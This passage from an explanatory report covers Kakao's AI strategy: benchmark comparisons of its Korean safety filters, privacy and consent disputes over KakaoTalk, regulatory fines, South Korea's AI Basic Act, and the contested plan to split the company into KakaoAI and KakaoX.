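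Kakao said its filters beat leading foreign models in Korean. On its internal test, its Siren filter scored 0.926, against 0.862 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.692 for Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3. Kakao built its test data at four levels of difficulty, from clear violations of its policies to long or garbled sentences. But it also defined the risk categories, which gives its model an advantage over filters built around other definitions.

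A test by KT, a telecoms company with a rival filter, gave a less favorable result. KT ran the main Kanana Safeguard model on 7,342 texts from its own collection and 29,146 from a public Korean set, each split evenly between safe and unsafe texts. It scored the filters once on complete answers and once on answers still being generated, checking every 100 characters. The F1 scores below, out of 100, come from KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025).

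| Filter | KT's set, complete answers | KT's set, partial answers | Public set, complete answers | Public set, partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT's filter | 98.38 | 98.36 | 97.75 | 97.79 |
| Kanana Safeguard | 93.45 | 90.38 | 80.20 | 73.94 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 | 85.64 | 83.29 | 86.45 |

Kanana Safeguard did much better than Llama Guard 3 on KT's texts but worse on the public ones, so Kakao's claim to lead in Korean does not hold for every set of texts. KT also had an interest in the outcome, and it labelled the texts by its own list of risks, which includes some that Kakao's main filter is not meant to catch, such as an AI claiming to have emotions. The drop on partial answers is harder to dismiss, because chatbots usually show an answer as they write it. A service could avoid the problem by withholding each answer until the filter has checked all of it, but users would wait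 longer.

### What stays on the phone

Kakao's privacy claim is strongest for Kanana in KakaoTalk, whose model runs on the phone. Even there, Kakao can still collect records of how someone uses the service, though the conversation itself may stay on the phone. Financial News' *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off, will all my personal data* (2026) reports that Kakao said in February 2026 that people who refused the collection of their usage records would lose access to AI services that rely on them, "such as Kanana". Privacy will also depend on how well the phone removes personal details from the harder requests it passes to Kakao's servers.

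The separate Kanana app, by contrast, stored conversations on Kakao's servers and used OpenAI's models for some tasks. Before launch, Kakao asked the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, to review the plan, and the PIPC approved it in March 2025 on condition that Kakao add safeguards, according to MLex's *South Korean PIPC approves Kakao's AI agent messenger service with privacy safeguards* (2025). OpenAI was not to store the chats or train on them. Kakao's own model would handle sensitive details such as account numbers, and Kakao would encrypt personal information in anything it sent to OpenAI.

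Kakao also needed separate consent before it could train its own models on users' conversations. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI* calls this an "opt-out" but describes an opt-in, which protects users better because silence does not count as agreement.

That review covered an app that Kakao has since closed. ChatGPT for Kakao still has to send what people type to OpenAI's model. When Kakao presented the service in September 2025, it did not explain what data OpenAI would receive or how long OpenAI would keep it. The promises made for the Kanana app do not automatically apply to ChatGPT for Kakao.

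### The dispute over KakaoTalk's terms

In December 2025 Kakao announced new terms of service that would let it analyse usage records and patterns to recommend content and show advertisements. The terms would take effect on 4 February 2026, and Kakao would treat anyone who did not object within seven days as having agreed. Users complained that their only alternative to accepting was to leave.

Kakao answered that it would ask for separate consent before collecting any additional personal data, and that the seven-day rule came from the Fair Trade Commission's standard terms. It also said its privacy policy already covered such analysis and that existing services did it with users' consent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Revises Terms Ahead of AI Service Launch*.

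By February, posts on social media were warning people that Kakao would take their data unless they refused by the 11th. *If You Don't Refuse by the 11th, You Can't Use KakaoTalk*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that Kakao called this false but agreed to delete the clause in its new terms. The posts were wrong about the law, since new terms alone do not give a company the consent it needs. But if Kakao was already analysing usage records under its privacy policy, deleting the clause changed the wording of the terms more than how Kakao used the data.

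Consent is also at issue in Brand Message, a service that sends companies' advertisements through KakaoTalk. *Civic group files complaint against Kakao over alleged privacy law violations* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Seoul YMCA, a civic group, complained to the PIPC on 12 October 2026. The group alleges that Kakao matches phone numbers from advertisers with its own user database without permission, and tells advertisers how people respond. The PIPC is investigating, according to *카카오 '브랜드 메시지' 개인정보 논란···개보위 현장조사* (김, 2026). In an earlier survey by the same group, only 11.8 per cent of respondents remembered agreeing to advertising messages, according to *About 60% of KakaoTalk users annoyed by ad messages* (The Korea Times, 2026). The survey suggests that few users had made a deliberate choice, but it does not prove that Kakao lacked consent, because people forget what they have agreed to.

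### Fines for the handling of personal data

The ruling most relevant to AI came in January 2025, when the PIPC fined Kakao's affiliate Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won for sending users' data to Alipay, a Chinese payment company, without proper consent. Alipay used the data to build and run a model that predicted whether a customer would have enough money to pay in Apple's App Store. According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people, including Android users, who had no need for the prediction. The PIPC also ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

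Kakao Pay argues that it was outsourcing work to Alipay, not handing data to a third party. A company generally needs its users' consent to give their data to a third party, but only has to inform them if it outsources data processing abroad. The Seoul Administrative Court upheld the fine on 11 June 2026, and Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June (손, 2026, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). The transfers began long before Chung became chief executive and ended within two months of her appointment.

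Kakao is contesting a fine of 15.1 billion won over a data leak. At an appeal hearing in September 2026, it denied that the incident was a leak of personal information, while the PIPC maintained that Kakao's security had been inadequate (박, 2026, *'개인정보 유출' 카카오 151억 과징금 불복 항소심 시작…"유출 아냐" vs "보안조치 미흡"*).

Kakao has complied with the regulator in other matters. In July 2025 the PIPC recommended privacy improvements to KakaoTalk and four other large apps, and in May 2026 it confirmed that all five had made them, according to Digital Policy Alert. That August, Kakao and its affiliates held their first group-wide privacy conference and issued a joint declaration (박, 2026, *카카오, '프라이버시 컨퍼런스' 진행*).

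### What the law now requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to a legal guide by Chambers, it requires companies to tell users in advance when a service uses generative AI, label what the AI produces, and clearly mark artificial content that people could mistake for real. These duties apply to Kakao's assistants. When Kakao deleted the disputed clause from its terms, it left in a promise to notify users and label AI output.

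The Act's safety duties are heavier but apply to fewer systems. Developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. Kakao's phone models are probably too small to qualify, so their safety testing is largely up to Kakao.

Privacy law may put more pressure on Chung. Since 11 September 2026 it has made the chief executive ultimately responsible for how a company handles personal data. According to Hwawoo's *기타정책동향*, the maximum fine for the worst cases has risen from 3 to 10 per cent of total revenue. These cases include repeated serious violations within three years and violations that harm at least 10 million people, and KakaoTalk has almost five times that many users.

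## The plan to split Kakao, and how investors and analysts judge the AI turn

### Doubts before the split

Kakao's shares had lost almost half their value by the time Chung proposed splitting the company. They peaked at 71,600 won in June 2025 and were at 46,400 won on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Today. They closed at 38,700 won on 20 August, the day before the announcement. Kakao reported its record 2025 profit while the shares were falling. When shareholders gave Chung a second term in March, she said she felt responsible for the weak share price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Jungsin A's Second Term' Kakao Accelerates AI-Centered Business Restructuring (Comprehensive)*.

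That spring, Korea Investment & Securities cut its target price (the level it expects the shares to reach) to 70,000 won, and DB Financial Investment cut its target to 69,000. Hanwha Investment & Securities stayed at 85,000. All three brokers still thought the shares were cheap. But the market generally thought AI mainly kept people in KakaoTalk longer and made its advertising more efficient. Brokers did not expect AI to contribute fully to revenue until after 2027, and in the meantime it was adding to costs.

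### How the split would work

On 21 August 2026, Kakao's board approved a plan to split the company. KakaoTalk and the AI business would move into a new company, KakaoAI. The existing company would be renamed KakaoX, keep the affiliates and invest in new businesses. The table combines the terms in Lee (2026), in *85% of Kakao Board Issues Involve Subsidiaries*, and in other reports from the briefing and later shareholder meetings.

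| | KakaoAI | KakaoX |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Chung Shin-a | Kim Do-young, head of Kakao Investment |
| Main businesses | KakaoTalk, KakaoMap, advertising, shopping, AI | Stakes in KakaoBank, Kakao Pay, Kakao Mobility and Kakao Entertainment; new investments |
| Cash at the start (August plan) | About 2.3 trillion won | About 2.3 trillion won, plus 4.1 trillion in subsidiaries |
| Revenue in 2025 | 2.7 trillion won | 5.6 trillion won, without KakaoBank |
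| Revenue target for 2030 | Over 6 trillion won | Over 10 trillion won, without KakaoBank |
| Payments to shareholders | 20 to 35 per cent of adjusted free cash flow, at most 40 | 30 per cent of dividends received and of investment gains |

Kakao's shareholders would receive shares in both companies. At the ratio Kakao announced in November, someone with 100 Kakao shares would end up with about 39 in KakaoAI and 61 in KakaoX, plus cash for any fraction of a share. When Kakao listed KakaoBank and Kakao Pay, by contrast, its shareholders received no shares in them. The old complaint could still return if KakaoX lists another affiliate, such as Kakao Mobility. Kim Do-young said KakaoX would follow the official guidelines on such listings.

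Some shareholders objected that KakaoAI's share of the split, originally 36 shares in every 100, was too small. Kakao based the ratio on the book value of net assets, and a messenger built in-house counts for little in a company's accounts, however much it earns. Kakao raised KakaoAI's share to 39 by assigning it another 263.6 billion won in cash, among other changes, according to 변.

The ratio fixes how many shares people receive, and trading then sets their price. Kim Do-young told shareholders in September that on the first day of trading each share can open at anything from half to double its reference price and then rise by up to another 30 per cent, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 주주 환원 계획은, 분할 후 주가는 어떻게⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오*. A share with a reference price of 35,000 won could therefore open at 70,000 and finish the day at 91,000.

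Shareholders also asked whether the split was meant to strengthen founder Kim Beom-su's control. After a spin-off, a founder can swap shares in the operating business for new shares in the company that holds the stakes, which increases his share of that company. Kakao's finance chief, Shin Jong-hwan, said there were no plans for such a swap or for turning KakaoX into a legal holding company. Kim would remain the largest shareholder of both companies and stay out of their management, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao to spinoff core biz to strengthen AI capabilities*.

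The split would narrow Chung's job. According to Edaily, Kim Do-young told reporters that Kakao would no longer need the CA Council, the body through which Chung has steered the affiliates.

### Kakao's case for splitting

Kakao's main argument is that its affiliates take up too much of its leaders' attention. Over the past five years, 23 of the board's major decisions, or about 85 per cent, concerned subsidiaries. Many dealt with subsidiaries that were in trouble or needed money. Subsidiaries also accounted for 84 per cent of the 32 cases that the investment committee handled in the past year.

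These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If 23 decisions make up 85 per cent, the board took only about 27 major decisions in five years, and the count does not show how long any of them took. A company selling and merging dozens of affiliates will also make many decisions about them. When a reporter asked why another reorganisation was necessary, Kim Do-young cited the urgency of consumer AI but said it was difficult to give specific examples of delayed decisions.

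The other argument is that Kakao's shares are priced below the value of its businesses. Kakao said that brokers' sum-of-the-parts valuations, which add up estimates of what each business would be worth separately, came to 34.2 trillion won, with 12.6 trillion for the core business and 21.6 trillion for the subsidiaries. Kakao's average market value over the previous three months was 16.8 trillion, or 51 per cent less. Kim Do-young blamed the gap on the mix of businesses, since someone who wants to invest in AI may not want a taxi company or a music agency.

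A split could help with that, but the gap seems too large for that to be the only problem. If investors accepted the 12.6 trillion won for the core business, they were paying only 4.2 trillion for subsidiaries that analysts valued at 21.6 trillion, a discount of about 80 per cent. It seems more likely that many investors doubted the estimates themselves, and a split would not make the businesses earn more.

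### The targets for 2030

KakaoAI's revenue would have to grow by about 17 per cent a year to rise from 2.7 trillion won in 2025 to 6 trillion in 2030. Kakao cites annual growth of around 20 per cent, which would bring revenue to 6.7 trillion. It also wants an operating margin of at least 30 per cent and annual EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of more than 2 trillion won, nearly triple the roughly 700 billion won it expects KakaoAI to start with.

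Jeon Hyun-soo, who leads business performance at Kakao, broke the revenue target down for small shareholders in October. Advertising would bring in 3 trillion won, shopping 2 trillion and AI the rest. Jeon called the target quite challenging but said it was more than a slogan.

If all of KakaoAI's 2025 revenue had come from advertising and shopping, these two businesses would have to grow by about 13 per cent a year to reach 5 trillion won. That is plausible for a while, because KakaoTalk's advertising and shopping business grew by 13 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But Kakao would have to keep up that pace for five years and also build an AI business worth 1 trillion won. Jeon said some of the AI revenue would be tied to advertising, so it may be hard to tell how much of it is new.

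According to Lee, Kakao plans to start earning money from AI in 2027 and wants it to provide at least 10 per cent of KakaoAI's revenue by 2028. If total revenue grew steadily towards the 2030 target, 10 per cent would be roughly 440 billion won in 2028. Kakao plans to earn part of this from search advertising, where it wants a market share of at least 5 per cent by 2030.

All of this depends on people using the AI. Kakao aims for 20 million daily AI users by 2030 and expects time spent in KakaoTalk to rise by more than half. Chung pointed out that about 30 million people already chat on KakaoTalk every day, so two in three of them would have to use its AI daily. She also said that AI users spend over 50 per cent more time in the app than other users. But heavy KakaoTalk users are probably more likely to try its AI, so the difference does not show that AI caused the extra time.

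The number of people already using Kakao's AI is also uncertain. According to Edaily, Chung said at the August briefing that 60 to 70 per cent of KakaoTalk's monthly users used Kanana. That would be at least 30 million people, but she expects KakaoTalk's AI services to have only about 10 million users in total by the end of 2026, so the percentage probably refers to a smaller group. In September, Kakao gave small shareholders a lower target for 2026 of 5 million monthly users.

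KakaoX must grow by about 12 per cent a year to reach its target. Its main subsidiaries grew by 8.6 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Kakao, and the content business has since been shrinking.

### How the market responded

Kakao's shares closed down 7.49 per cent at 35,800 won on the day of the announcement, after falling by about 13 per cent at one point. Nam (2026), in *Kakao spin-off plan faces lingering investor distrust*, puts the loss of market value at 1.8 trillion won, but the closing prices imply about 1.3 trillion. By 28 August the shares had recovered only to 36,850 won.

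Analysts blamed the fall partly on memories of the separate listings, according to *Kakao Plummets Over 13% During Trading Hours Amid Split Rumors* (Park, 2026). All five brokers in the table then lowered their valuations. The last column shows each new price target multiplied by Kakao's roughly 444 million shares.

| Broker | Old target (won) | New target (won) | Value of all Kakao shares at the new target (trillion won) |
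|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwoom | 110,000 | 70,000 | 31.1 |
| Hana | 58,000 | 50,000 | 22.2 |
| Daol | 60,000 | 45,000 | 20.0 |
| Samsung | 49,000 | 40,000 | 17.8 |
| Meritz | 52,000 | 37,000 | 16.4 |

All these values are below the 34.2 trillion won that Kakao had cited, four of them far below. The comparison is rough, because a target price can include discounts that a sum of the parts leaves out. Still, much of the gap that the split was supposed to close disappeared because analysts lowered their valuations towards the market price.

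The analysts' main worry was the holding-company discount, the lower value that investors put on stakes held through a parent. KakaoX would consist mainly of such stakes, and KakaoTalk's profits had so far offset much of the discount. Meritz thought the discount would become more likely after the split and saw no tangible results yet from Kakao's plans to earn money from AI. It cut its rating from "Buy" to "Hold". Daol argued that investors had valued Kakao for owning the subsidiaries and the AI business together, and that the split required a new way of valuing the company. Daol still preferred KakaoAI to KakaoX.

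Samsung Securities also moved to "Hold". It accepted that the form of the split protects existing shareholders from dilution, but thought the shares were cheap partly because investors had little confidence in Kakao's AI services. It also shared the worry that the split would make it harder for AI agents to combine KakaoTalk with payments and taxis. Kakao replies that contracts can keep the services connected, and cites a membership scheme it is preparing across taxis, content and shopping.

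Kiwoom was the most optimistic, despite making the largest cut. It valued KakaoAI at about 17.5 trillion won and KakaoX at 13.5 trillion. Dividing Kakao's market value by the original ratio gave the two companies only 5.8 trillion and 10 trillion, so Kiwoom saw KakaoAI as the better investment. But that comparison makes KakaoAI look especially cheap, because the 5.8 trillion comes from the accounting ratio and the shares have not started trading.

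Oh Dong-hwan, an analyst at Samsung, said the result would depend on whether KakaoAI gains more value than KakaoX loses, and considered the larger discount on KakaoX fairly clear but the premium for KakaoAI uncertain. Kim So-hye of Hanwha, which had kept the highest of the three spring targets, welcomed the simpler structure but wanted to see daily users, time spent and transactions before paying extra for an AI company.

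### The union and small shareholders

Crew Union opposed the plan within days. At a rally on 26 August, it said it would try to defeat the split by persuading the National Pension Service, South Korea's public pension fund, and other shareholders to vote against it (정, 2026, *"인적분할 반대" 카카오 노조, 12월 주총 부결 추진⋯사측 "소통 이어갈 것"*). The union's leader, Seo Seung-wook, said it could accept a split in principle, but only after management had explained what had gone wrong at Kakao and how it would fix it. The union also wants to bargain for all the affiliates together and has not ruled out a strike.

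Chung said at the August briefing that most headquarters staff would move to KakaoAI on unchanged terms. That does not settle the union's concern about later sales and mergers, which could affect staff at either company.

Kakao held an online meeting for small shareholders on 16 September, when its shares closed at 33,500 won, according to 정 (2026), in *"인적분할로 AI 기업 확립, 2030년 매출 6조"⋯160만명 소액주주 달래기 나선 카카오*. On 20 October, it held its first in-person meeting with them, in Seoul. 유 reports that one shareholder there asked why Kakao had to split at all when investors were already putting up with a falling share price. Kim Do-young answered that making decisions for the core business and the affiliates at the same time was inefficient.

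In other answers at the October meeting, Kim Do-young called talk of further affiliate sales a baseless rumour and said management had never discussed them. Shin denied any plan to sell new shares to a chosen investor and said KakaoAI earned enough cash to pay for its AI investment. These assurances describe management's plans at the time and do not bind future boards. A year after Chung gave a similar assurance about Daum, Kakao was preparing to sell it.

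Another shareholder asked whether management would take responsibility if the shares did not recover. Kim Do-young said the new boards would discuss linking executives' pay to shareholder value, but made no specific commitment.

### Results in 2026

Kakao's business did well while its shares fell. Revenue and operating profit reached record highs in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 6 per cent to 2.087 trillion won and operating profit by 7 per cent to 240.3 billion won, the best third quarter in Kakao's history, according to 정. These growth rates exclude the games and healthcare businesses that Kakao has sold. Revenue grew by 21 per cent for taxis, payments and similar services, but fell by 17 per cent for online comics and other stories and by 10 per cent for music.

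Shin said Kakao could still meet its goals for the year of at least 10 per cent revenue growth and a 10 per cent operating margin. The third-quarter margin was 11.5 per cent, but revenue growth was below 10 per cent, so growth in the other three quarters would have to average more than 10 per cent.

Chung told investors on 5 November that she accepted the market's "painful" verdict on the slow spread of Kakao's AI services. She promised to put all of Kakao's resources into releasing better AI services quickly. One of them, AI Crew, is meant to help small businesses run advertisements, and Kakao planned to begin a closed test in December. The test could give an early sign of whether AI brings in new advertisers.

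She also said that the gap between the market's view of Kakao and the company's own view of its prospects had never been wider. Kakao announced that it would buy back and cancel 150 billion won of its own shares, which leaves each remaining share with a slightly larger part of the company. KakaoX had already planned to buy back 300 billion won of shares after the split, using gains from selling its stake in Dunamu, a cryptocurrency exchange operator, and Kakao brought half of that forward rather than adding to it.

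Kakao planned to buy back 5,154,639 shares for the 150 billion won, or about 29,100 won each. That is a quarter below the share price on the day before it announced the split.

### The vote and the timetable

The split needs two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and the votes in favour must represent at least a third of all Kakao's shares. Small shareholders own 64.83 per cent, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카카오 인적분할 내년 2월로⋯1500억원 규모 자사주는 조기 소각*. If none of them voted, almost every other shareholder would have to support the split to reach a third. Shin said that management would reconsider if shareholders rejected the plan.

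Kakao has delayed the split twice. The first delay, announced on 5 November, came because the Korea Exchange needed more time to review KakaoAI's listing, according to *Kakao delays split, speeds up W150b share buyback* (Jie, 2026). The table shows that change, including the new record date from *카카오, 인적분할 일정 한 달 연기···카카오AI 출범 내년 2월로* (유, 2026). Only people who own shares on that date can vote.

| Step | August plan | Plan of 5 November |
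|---|---|---|
| Record date | 23 November 2026 | 18 December 2026 |
| Shareholders' vote | 17 December 2026 | 15 January 2027 |
| Split takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| Trading in both companies begins | 27 January 2027 | 25 February 2027 |

On 8 December Kakao postponed the split again, to March 2027, according to *카카오 인적분할 또 연기…내년 3월로* (서, 2026). The February dates for the split and the start of trading therefore no longer apply.
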